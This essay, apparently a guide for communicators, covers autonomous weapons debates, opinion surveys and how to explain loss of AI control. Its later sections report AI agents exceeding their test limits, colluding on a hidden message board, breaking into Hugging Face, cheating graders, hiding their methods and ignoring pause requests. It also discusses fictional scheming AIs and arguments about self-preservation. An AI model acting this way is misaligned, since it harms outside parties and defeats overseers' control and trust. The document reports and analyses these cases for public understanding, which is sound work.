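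*Every War Is Now a Drone War* (Bateman and Feldstein, 2026) calls drones a defining weapon in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, and says states and armed groups are racing to mass-produce them. Autonomy has come more slowly, and the paper discusses why full autonomy has not appeared. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) nevertheless describes autonomous drones as an important feature of the war in Ukraine. The two descriptions need not conflict, because people also use "autonomous" for a drone that flies the last stretch by itself towards a target a person has picked. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The definition also excludes software that proposes targets for air strikes, which the United States reportedly used against Iran in 2026.

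Weapons that do meet the definition tend to look less dramatic. After launch, the Israeli Harpy searches for enemy radar signals and dives into the source, and its operators can't call it off once it has found a match. The Future of Life Institute said in 2021 that "slaughterbots" had already been used on the battlefield, but that stretches the name well beyond the film's face-recognising swarms. Anyone who illustrates autonomous weapons with footage from Ukraine should check whether a person or the weapon chose the target in that particular attack.

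Scharre was most scornful of the idea that people would be helpless against small drones, calling it a "farce". He said the US government was working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare them, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell and colleagues replied with the example of the German bombing of Britain in the Second World War. They argued that few populations have had a stronger motive to find a defence, yet after 40,000 bomber sorties British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective, worse than nine months earlier.

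Today's drones fare much worse than those bombers. A forum essay, *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, puts the share that never reach their targets at 75%. Even if that is roughly right, 250 drones out of a thousand would get through, and some of the other 750 presumably broke down rather than being stopped by defences. The essay's main argument is that successful defences push designers towards autonomy. A jammer cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so it doesn't work on a drone without a pilot, though chicken wire stops both kinds. Scharre was right that defences exist, but jamming, one of the most useful, gives armies a reason to build the weapon Russell fears.

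Part of the argument about terrorists was that they could afford autonomous weapons. Russell and colleagues thought that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State group's estimated $2 billion budget in 2015 could have bought millions of them on a black market, whose existence they had to assume. "Millions" is generous, since two million drones at $1,000 each would have used up the entire budget. But ten thousand would have cost only $10 million, which suggests that money would not be the obstacle.

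In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre observed that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible but disagreed about how institutions would react. Scharre ended the exchange by pointing to recent attacks by armed groups, one with 13 homemade drones on a Russian air base in Syria and another with three remote-controlled boats on an oil tanker, and predicted more like them. That was a good prediction. *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls small commercial drones in the hands of violent extremists "a rapidly growing terrorist threat". But the air base attack used only 13 drones, which people can steer by hand, whereas Russell has thousands in mind.

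### Whether a treaty would help

Scharre argued that a ban could not keep crude autonomous drones from terrorists because the underlying technology is already everywhere, just as nobody can stop terrorists from driving cars into crowds. Russell answered, in the interview with Crowder, that a treaty is meant to limit quantity. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has kept anyone from mass-producing them, partly because chemical companies have to check who places large orders. A group with a few dozen drones can use human pilots instead. Only an attacker with tens of thousands needs autonomy, and a treaty could make that many hard to buy.

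So Scharre's objection refutes a film that promises a treaty will stop every terrorist with a drone, but it weakens Russell's actual claim much less. The comparison with chemicals also has a weakness, because an inspector can trace 500 tons of a chemical more easily than software that anyone can copy to make a piloted drone autonomous. And armies already buy small drones in bulk, so a treaty limited to autonomy would leave large stocks of the hardware in circulation.

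Nobody can settle this by experience, because there is no treaty. The latest UN conference on the subject ended on 21 November 2026. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, but the 128 parties decide by consensus. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that around two in the morning on the last night, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russia objected, both phrases were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

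In 2017 Russell thought a ban within ten years was less likely than not, and he named Russia as the most likely obstacle. The expert group is now drafting until the end of 2028, so a ban by the end of 2027 would have to come from outside these talks. Counting the lack of a ban against the film would be unfair, because most governments did come to support the idea of a treaty, whatever persuaded them. Winning over more of the public in those countries would not stop Russia or the United States from vetoing one. American public opinion might matter more, and most of the experiments have been done in the United States.

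### Opinion depends on the scenario

Campaigners often cite public opposition to autonomous weapons as a legal argument. Under the Martens clause, a provision in the laws of war, the "dictates of the public conscience" apply where no specific rule exists, and Human Rights Watch has cited the clause in arguing against these weapons. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the claim of public opposition with a survey in 2013 and found that about 55% of American adults opposed such weapons.

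Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suspected that the answer depended on the circumstances. In *Public Opinion and the Killer Robot Debate* (2016), he asked some Americans a question much like Carpenter's, with no further context, and 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Support was significantly higher among people who first read that the weapons would protect US troops or were more effective than the alternatives. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

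Carpenter objected on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the survey's scenarios gave people only reasons to favour the weapons. No participant read about a robot malfunctioning or killing civilians, or about wars becoming more likely. Carpenter compared this to asking people about torture after telling them that a bomb is ticking and that torture works. On this view, conscience holds people back from a forbidden act even when it would be useful, so a survey that stresses usefulness does not measure it. Horowitz replied that some participants had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. Horowitz also saw little point in adding an unfavourable scenario, because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed and the survey aimed to find out how firm that opposition was.

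Carpenter makes the stronger argument about conscience, but Horowitz's question is closer to a communicator's, because films and arms manufacturers' advertisements also present scenarios. Horowitz showed that scenarios favourable to autonomous weapons can win people over. Carpenter asked for an unfavourable scenario, roughly like the one in *Slaughterbots*, which Horowitz left for future research.

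### Mistakes matter more than blame

Rosendorf and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, looked at three common objections to autonomous weapons: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody can be held responsible for them, and that killing by machine violates human dignity. In June 2022 they gave 999 American adults a story about a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the story, a commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village. Participants chose between sending a drone with a human pilot and one whose software picks the target.

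A computer assigned participants to five groups. One group learned only that civilians might be at risk. The others also read figures, said to come from earlier operations, on how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents. In the first group, 7% chose the autonomous drone.

The researchers report the other results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 7% share is odds of 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075. Among people who read that both drones made equally many mistakes, the odds were about twice as high, or 0.151, which corresponds to a share of 0.151 / 1.151 = 13%. The remaining calculations are in the table. The researchers report only the 7% share directly, and the other shares are approximate.

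| Stated risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents | Odds ratio compared with the row above | Approximate share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---:|---:|
| No figures given | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 | 61% |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 | 66% |

The jump from 13% to about 61% is very large for a few words of text. The rise from 61% to 66% could be chance. It seems that most people who can be persuaded by greater accuracy need only a modest advantage, while about a third prefer a human pilot even if many more civilians would die.

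A separate survey of 300 people helps explain the low starting point. They guessed that the risk of a mistake was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the piloted drone, so fear of mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

Legal accountability made no detectable difference to support for autonomous drones. People who read that the two drones were equally accurate and that officers would answer for any unlawful killing were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only about the equal accuracy. In another survey, of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were neither more nor less likely than the others to support using one.

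The evidence on dignity is weaker. A month after the experiment, 836 of the participants answered three questions about dignity, and there was limited evidence that those more concerned with it were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This is a correlation, and one of the questions was whether "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans", which is close to asking about autonomous weapons again.

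The experiment has two limits that matter to campaigners. Participants had to pick one of the drones and could not call off the strike, so someone who chose the autonomous drone might still want a treaty against it. They also had no reason to doubt the figures, whereas in a real debate the manufacturer would publish them and critics would dispute them.

Rosendorf and three colleagues later used the design in Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about targeting mistakes, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect. The centre's summary doesn't give the size of any effect, so the type of enemy may still have made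 a small difference.

### The objection is narrower than "military AI"

In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), ranging from the analysis of satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention. That last use came bottom in every country. Even so, its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The researchers give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

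People who believe AI benefits society were much more favourable towards the six uses. Each extra point on a seven-point measure of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness, or readiness to use military force, with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to letting machines kill made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together (−0.01). It mattered for the fully autonomous weapon, but much less than perceived benefits did. Their standardised coefficients, which allow comparison between predictors, were −0.17 for moral opposition and 0.74 for perceived benefits.

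Respondents who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. This should worry anyone who plans to frighten people about AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of these respondents regard AI as powerful, expect other countries to arm themselves with it and don't want their own to fall behind. The survey can't confirm this explanation, because it measured each person once and didn't test what happens when perceived risk changes. Still, *Slaughterbots* could plausibly convince some viewers that their own army needs autonomous weapons.

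The wording of a question also affects how much opposition people express. When Quinnipiac University polled Americans in March 2026 about the military using AI "to select military targets", 51% were opposed and 36% in favour. The question didn't specify whether a person would approve each target. Among the youngest generation of adults, 69% were opposed, while the oldest, born before 1946, were in favour by 47% to 32%. An image that leaves the human role equally vague will probably draw objections to AI, to war and to autonomy all at once, making it unclear which of them a treaty would satisfy.

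### Choosing what the image shows

None of these researchers showed anyone a picture or a film, so the lessons for image-makers are partly inference. The experiments are most useful for deciding whether the weapon shown should malfunction. People already expect autonomous weapons to hit the wrong target, and a drone that mistakes a wedding for a convoy would confirm that expectation. But a manufacturer can respond by promising better software, and the Nigerian scenario suggests that this response would work well. *Slaughterbots* avoids the problem because its drones do exactly what their users want, and more accurate ones would be worse. No one has tested whether audiences find a weapon that works as intended more or less disturbing than one that makes a mistake.

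A third possible example, also untested, is based on how target profiles work. A drone programmed to strike anyone carrying a long metal object near a certain road kills a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe. The sensors are accurate and the farmer matches the profile, but a person watching the screen might have recognised the pipe. The example shows what human judgment adds without suggesting that the machine has rebelled, which would bring in the separate subject of loss of control.

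The farmer is a civilian, and most image-makers will prefer a civilian victim. Rosendorf and colleagues showed that the risk to civilians matters a great deal, but they did not compare it with a risk to soldiers. Modest acceptance of a system that destroys "enemy units" suggests that a dead soldier would arouse less sympathy. There is still a reason to show one, because viewers who have seen only murdered students may agree with Russia that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, and these viewers may not realise that the prohibition the ICRC and the Future of Life Institute want would cover weapons that target people, including soldiers.

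The experiments don't show how the choice of who uses the weapon affects people's reactions. The four-country study varied the enemy, not the user. A story in which a state uses the weapon is closer to present-day war, and to what a treaty would regulate, than one about terrorists. Terrorists are easy to present as villains, and many Americans already fear people who misuse AI more than AI acting on its own. But a terrorist plot needs the black market and the large coordinated attack that Scharre found implausible, and terrorists do not sign treaties. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre described a danger that involves states, a "flash war" in which automated systems on two sides react to each other so fast that people struggle to stop the escalation, as has happened with trading software in financial markets. That scenario would be harder to film, because it has no villain and most of it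 takes place in milliseconds.

No one has compared how people respond to a swarm and to a single weapon. Rosendorf's participants read about one drone and one strike, so Russell's central point about scale remains untested. One drone is enough to explain a target profile, but on screen it looks just like a piloted drone, and a narrator has to explain the difference. A swarm of ten thousand makes the difference visible, because no army could find ten thousand pilots. It also makes viewers wonder why nobody shoots the drones down. A filmmaker could answer by showing nets and gunfire stopping most of the swarm while the rest get through, which would be more believable than the perfect weapon in *Slaughterbots* and almost as alarming.

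## Showing how people could lose control of AI

Communicators who want to explain loss of control have to show a process, because there is no weapon to film. Some use a thought experiment, others write a detailed story about the future, and since the summer of 2026 they have also been able to use real incidents.

### The paperclip maximiser

In the best-known thought experiment, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible (*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2003). It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists every attempt to change its goal. Bostrom used the example to argue that a machine's motives need not be anything like a person's.

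*The superintelligent will* (Bostrom, 2012) later set out the two claims behind the paperclip example. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a system could be brilliant and still pursue something people find worthless. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent systems with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, a system that makes paperclips and one that cures diseases can both do more with extra energy and raw material, and neither can do anything once somebody has switched it off. If both claims are right, a system with a harmless-sounding goal could take what people need to live, and prevent them from stopping it, without any hostility towards them.

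Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on a website for AI safety researchers, credits the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It explains that paperclips were chosen because they seem harmless and stir little emotion. Many people misunderstand the example and picture a paperclip company that gives its AI an order, forgets to say when to stop, and gets far more paperclips than it wanted. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people give the system a different goal, but training leaves it with one that they never chose and that looks arbitrary to them. Researchers call a badly specified goal a failure of outer alignment, and a goal that emerges by accident in training a failure of inner alignment.

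The confusion is understandable, since Bostrom himself suggests in his paper that the paperclip goal could come from programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". Still, the two versions need different remedies. A company can deal with careless wording by checking its instructions, but better instructions won't be enough if training can produce goals that nobody chose.

Small real cases illustrate both failures. In its account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes a game-playing AI from about ten years ago that was supposed to win a boat race. It circled, collecting the same targets for points, and never finished the course. Scoring points was a badly specified goal. In the coin experiment described earlier, the goal was fine, but the agent had learned to go to a place instead of to the coin. Neither case requires the audience to imagine a superintelligence,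 so a communicator who only needs to explain misalignment could leave out the paperclip example.

Another common reaction is that the paperclip maximiser is stupid. A listener may think that anything clever enough to take over the world would realise that nobody needs so many paperclips. The wiki page acknowledges that the behaviour may look more like "super-stupidity". The answer is that the system might understand perfectly well what people want without acting on it, just as a con artist understands a victim's wishes without serving them. But this explanation takes longer than the example, and by then the audience may have decided that the whole worry is silly. The page also offers a more serious version, in which a system with the goal of eliminating cancer kills everyone who could get it. That sounds less absurd, but it again draws the audience's attention to the careless instruction.

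Even an audience that understands the example correctly learns only that such a catastrophe is conceivable. Bostrom gives the system enormous power at the outset, so explaining how it got the factories, or why nobody shut it down in the first week, requires a longer story.

### Two detailed futures

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows an invented company called OpenBrain almost month by month. The causal steps are roughly these:

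1. OpenBrain builds AI agents mainly to speed up its own research, and each generation helps to build the next. In early 2026 the agents make algorithmic progress 50% faster. By September 2027 they make it about 50 times faster.
2. China steals one of the models, and neither country feels able to slow down.
3. The agents stop reasoning in readable text, so researchers can't follow what they are doing. Training has rewarded one model, Agent-4, for succeeding at tasks and appearing honest, and it secretly begins to design a successor that will serve its own aims.
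4. Researchers find signs of this, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to carry on.

The story then has two endings. In one, the committee carries on, and the successor wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain returns to systems whose reasoning people can read, and humans keep control, although a small group of them ends up with great power.

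Any reader will be familiar with spies, rivalry and a committee under pressure, but not with the speed of step 1. Whether research can go from 1.5 times to 50 times its normal pace in under two years depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for computers to finish experiments. The estimates come with long technical supplements defending them, but a lay reader can't judge these and has to decide whether to trust them.

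Readers also have to take step 3 on trust, though this is less obvious. The narrator can tell them what Agent-4 is secretly aiming at, while real researchers would have only its behaviour and some ambiguous measurements. Because readers know something that nobody in OpenBrain's position could know for certain, they may think the committee more foolish than it is.

Sceptics can also check the story's dates. If its events don't happen by the end of 2027, some readers will conclude that the argument was wrong, although the year was meant as a plausible guess and the argument would work just as well with later dates.

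Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take more liberties in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The middle of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI made by an invented company called Galvanic. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on hard mathematical problems, using an enormous number of chips. Sable doesn't reason in English, so nobody can follow its thoughts. Training has left it with preferences nobody intended, and it works out that it could satisfy them better outside the company's control, but hides this. Later it gets copies of itself running elsewhere, acquires money, and hires or manipulates people to do what it can't do itself. It then releases an engineered disease that causes cancer on a vast scale. People hand over more computing power in the hope of a cure, and robots take over the work of those who have died. With these resources, Sable becomes even more capable, develops technology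 no human understands, and uses up the planet.

Readers have to take the end of the story on trust more than any other part. By assumption, a system cleverer than any person would do things that people can't foresee, so nobody can check whether the final technology is feasible. Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask readers to believe in the cancer plague specifically. They compare the situation to dropping an ice cube into hot water, where nobody can predict each molecule's path but everybody can predict that the ice will melt. However, people are confident about ice because they have watched it melt many times, and nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. The comparison therefore helps only readers who already accept that far greater intelligence would win. A reader who finds the plague far-fetched, and then hears that the details don't matter, may also feel that Yudkowsky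 and Soares have changed their claim to avoid the objection.

Each story comes true only if every one of its steps happens, so it is less likely than it feels while reading. No published experiment seems to have tested either story on the general public, and the Harvard survey described earlier did not test the book's story on its own. A communicator can still reduce what an audience has to take on trust by showing that some of the steps have happened on a small scale, as several did in July 2026.

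### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a test run by OpenAI, AI agents had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but the agents found a way to communicate with one another. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

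OpenAI investigated what happened, and so did an outside team from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) summarises their findings for a lay audience. Of tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 found a secret message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They often wrote that hacking a real company had nothing to do with their assignment, but most continued. The investigators found a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, but none that did. Agents also worked hard to hide how they had obtained their answers.

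Most of the agents had already got the correct answers by cheating. They had read online that the grading software would also check their method, and they kept attacking Hugging Face partly to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the software had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

Communicators can cite this as real evidence for steps that *AI 2027* and the story of Sable had to invent. AI systems coordinated without permission, collected passwords and concealed what they had done, and the people in charge took days to notice. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had earlier failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Other steps in those stories are still fiction. The agents did not outwit anyone who was trying to stop them, and they were not one organised mind. OpenAI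 describes agents that blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world case of what researchers had long worried about. It would not qualify under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. It looks closest to a deviation, the mildest of the three degrees on the scale that Stix and colleagues use. Booth adds that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. That warning is fair, but a film that uses it should make clear that these examples are hypothetical.

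ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) reports two complaints from sceptics. One is that OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test, so the result should not have been very surprising. The other comes from John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, who said that OpenAI needed to raise money and that investors hear its stories about danger as stories about power. This is a good reason to distrust how the company describes the incident, but a weaker reason to doubt that the break-in happened, because Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was behind it. The outside investigation adds only limited assurance. It took six days and covered a narrow part of the episode, and the researchers relied on AI to read most of the material. That AI sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

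### What retellings leave out

Anyone who uses a real incident has to get it right, because critics can look it up. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the new model and its faults. According to a footnote, a researcher eating a sandwich in a park discovered that the model had got out of a secured test computer when an unexpected email from it arrived. Booth retells this vivid incident as the moment when Anthropic realised that Mythos "had gained unauthorized access".

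This leaves out that the model had been following instructions. Anthropic explains in the same document that a simulated user had told it to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher. The company was more concerned that the model then posted details of its success on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic also pointed out that this was not a full escape. The model had not shown that it could access its own weights, the numbers that make it up, which it would need to run independently of the company.

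Quanta Magazine's April 2026 essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* describes an older case. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4, unable to solve a visual puzzle that keeps out robots, hired a person online to do it and claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers had in fact told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account, a false name and a credit card, and nudged it when it lost track. GPT-4 did make up the excuse about its eyesight. Harari didn't invent his version, since OpenAI's system card also left out the researchers' part. A communicator therefore needs to find out what people told the system to do, and can't rely on the company's own summary for that. In the Hugging Face case, people had told the system to hack software, but not to hack another company.

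Even careful early accounts can turn out to be wrong. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave it to them. Anthropic said the cases were more like operational failures, since the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. In September Anthropic added a fourth case and withdrew that judgement.

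The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software where anyone could install it, then used a password leaked from one affected system to enter a security company's database. To find out whether the model had been honestly mistaken, researchers restarted it from various points in the record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. It acknowledged more often that it might be doing harm, but mostly carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had shown biased reasoning, the company's term for reading the evidence in whatever way let it continue with its task. In another case, an internal research model stopped attacking as soon as it realised its target was real, but it usually kept going when researchers re-ran that moment. Across the four cases, Anthropic found no coordination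 between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task.

The first reports about Hugging Face needed correcting too. Booth wrote on 24 July that the models had obtained information that helped them score higher, but a month later OpenAI reported that the models had gained nothing. A finished film is harder to correct than an article, so its makers have a reason to wait for the investigation or to leave out claims about what the software was thinking.

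### What persuaded people in the dial tests

The opinion research firm Engagious used a dial test to try out the Hugging Face story on ordinary listeners within weeks of the incident. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about what they hear. Researchers plot the combined readings against the script to see which passages put listeners off, then ask participants why.

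Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August. The script began with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and data centres, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with six policies, including incident reporting and a "kill switch". Trippenbach and colleagues did not test this progression from near harms to distant ones.

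In the first round, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what had happened at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both groups, and says that participants stopped seeing the future risks as implausible fearmongering.

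The incident may work better because listeners who think executives exaggerate for money have no reason to believe their predictions, but can accept that a break-in happened without trusting any of them. This explanation is a guess, and the evidence that the incident works better is thin. Engagious did not randomly assign participants to scripts, and it changed more than one thing between rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also acknowledged in the new script that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes might have made listeners more receptive, as might two or three more weeks of news about AI.

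The published summary doesn't give dial scores, the number of participants or the sponsor, so readers can't tell how large "sizable" is. Focus groups are usually small, and results from small groups vary a lot by chance. Suppose 3 of 10 conservatives found the first script convincing, and 6 of another 10 found the second convincing. The new script would seem to have doubled support. But if you split those 20 answers at random into two groups of ten, the second group would get at least six of the nine favourable answers about 18% of the time. Engagious reports the same pattern among men and women, which makes pure chance less likely, but readers can't tell how much less likely without the numbers.

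Participants in the first round supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident may have made the danger more believable without adding much support for the policies. If so, the incident is more useful for helping people understand loss of control than for winning votes for a kill switch.

The second round ended six days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their full reports, so participants heard an account without the most dramatic findings. According to Engagious, that account still worked, so a short, plain version may be enough.

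### An account in 150 words

Such a version has to keep the facts apart from the conclusions. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, separates what the models did, what the surrounding system permitted and what Hugging Face confirmed, which is a sensible division for readers interested in security. For an audience wondering whether AI will kill them, it is more useful to separate what happened, what it shows about control and what it does not show about extinction. Here is one way to do it in exactly 150 words:

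In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack software. It meant them to work separately and offline, but hundreds of copies teamed up, got onto the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face, looking for a way to pass the test. They took some private data. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had loosened some safeguards for the test, and took more than a week to notice. The incident shows that even a leading company can lose track of what its AI is doing, and that AI can get past barriers meant to contain it. It does not show that AI could kill everyone. The models were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI stopped them once it noticed. An AI that caused extinction would need far greater abilities, and people would have to fail to stop it. Experts disagree about how likely that is.

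The sentence about loosened safeguards weakens the story a little, but without it, a sceptic who later heard about them from someone else would have reason to feel misled. The story uses "lose track of" instead of the stronger "lose control of" because researchers disagree about whether this was loss of control, and 150 words leave no room to explain why. It leaves out the message board and its 70,000 messages because they would take up space without changing either conclusion.

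Campaigners will want to cut the last paragraph. Including it may well make the story less persuasive, though nobody has measured by how much. But without it, many listeners would draw the conclusion themselves, and a critic who pointed out that the models were cheating on a test would seem to have discredited the whole story. A campaigner who thinks extinction is likely can argue for that separately, by giving reasons to expect that models will become more capable and that people will fail to stop them.

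### Whether these stories project human motives onto software

The essay in Quanta Magazine argues more broadly that people fear machines that have desires, and that they see desires in software that has none. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames this on language. She argues that people credit chatbots with an instinct for self-preservation because chatbots talk, while nobody imagines that a video generator is scheming to stay switched on.

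Mitchell also rejects the reasoning behind the paperclip maximiser. Someone you send to fetch a coffee does not start by seizing the world's resources and making sure that nobody can interfere, and Mitchell sees no reason to assume that an intelligent machine would. Mitchell cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who thinks that large corporations really do pursue a single goal at any cost, and that people have modelled their fears about AI on them. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further, arguing that a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a living body, whose parts depend on each other and can fail. But nothing a chatbot writes affects whether it continues to exist.

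Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned about AI for years, gave the usual reply when Quanta's writer asked. An intelligent system that can set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive in order to achieve whatever goals people gave it. This is instrumental convergence again, and it doesn't require any fear of death. A chess program protects its king because losing the king loses the game, and nobody supposes that it is fond of the king. Di Paolo may be right about what it takes to care, but a system that didn't care could still avoid being switched off. Chiang's corporation fits the reply better than the objection, since a corporation has no body and feels nothing and can still do a lot of damage in pursuit of profit. (It does employ people who have motives, so the parallel isn't perfect.)

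Bostrom made the same point in 2003, when he warned that people misunderstand superintelligence because they imagine it as human. He offered the paperclip maximiser as a correction, so it is odd that critics now cite it as an example of the mistake.

Mitchell's coffee example is harder to answer, because it concerns what AI systems will do, and an argument about possible minds can't settle that. Events since the essay appeared have given the other side some support. The agents in OpenAI's test had a narrow task, but they collected passwords and access far beyond it. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered whatever might be useful to the group. But these agents came from a model whose training had rewarded cheating, and they were taking a hacking test that many of them could not pass honestly. Their behavior is therefore weak evidence that an AI that books restaurants would do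 the same. Stealing passwords to find an answer is also much less extreme than taking over the world to protect one's ability to look for answers.

Mitchell accepts that software without motives can be dangerous. She told Quanta that if these systems had access to people's bank accounts, the effects could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* examines what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced constraints. People can take that question seriously whether they think talk of machine desires is nonsense or expect superintelligence within five years.

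How open a story is to the objection depends on its wording. Basu reports that agents risked their own chance of success to help the group, and that one of them wrote "Sacrifice rational". Another was asked to accept "permadeath". These lines would be gripping in a film, but a model trained on an immense amount of human writing will produce human-sounding sentences whether or not it has the thoughts or feelings they express. A narrator can quote such a line, make clear that an agent produced the text, and say what the agent did next.

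Some goal language is unavoidable. "The models were trying to pass a test" borrows from human psychology, as chess commentators do when they say a program wants to trade queens, but it is acceptable because anyone can check it against what the models did. Nothing in the investigations supports "The models wanted to be free." Explanations that flatter the models need the same caution. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real companies because they believed they were in a simulation. The company was relying on the models' own accounts of what they believed, and in September it said it should not have done so.

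## Using or avoiding film robots

Film robots offer a quick way to give software a body and a motive. In *The Terminator* (1984), a machine with a metal skeleton under human skin travels back from 2029 to kill the mother of a future resistance leader. It serves Skynet, a military computer system that has turned on humanity. Campaigners, journalists and officials still refer to the Terminator and Skynet, sometimes to warn about AI and sometimes to make fun of the warnings.

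### What a film robot offers

A reader who sees a red-eyed metal skull knows before reading a word that the story is about dangerous machines. The reference is still current. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming* (Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues, 2026) discussed the long history of killer AI in film for the American broadcaster NPR. NPR billed these films as feeling more real than ever.

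Films also give people who disagree a shared reference. A general and a disarmament campaigner may define "autonomous" differently, but both know the story of Skynet. In a book quoted by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018), Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, wrote that he is "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate on autonomous weapons". He wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

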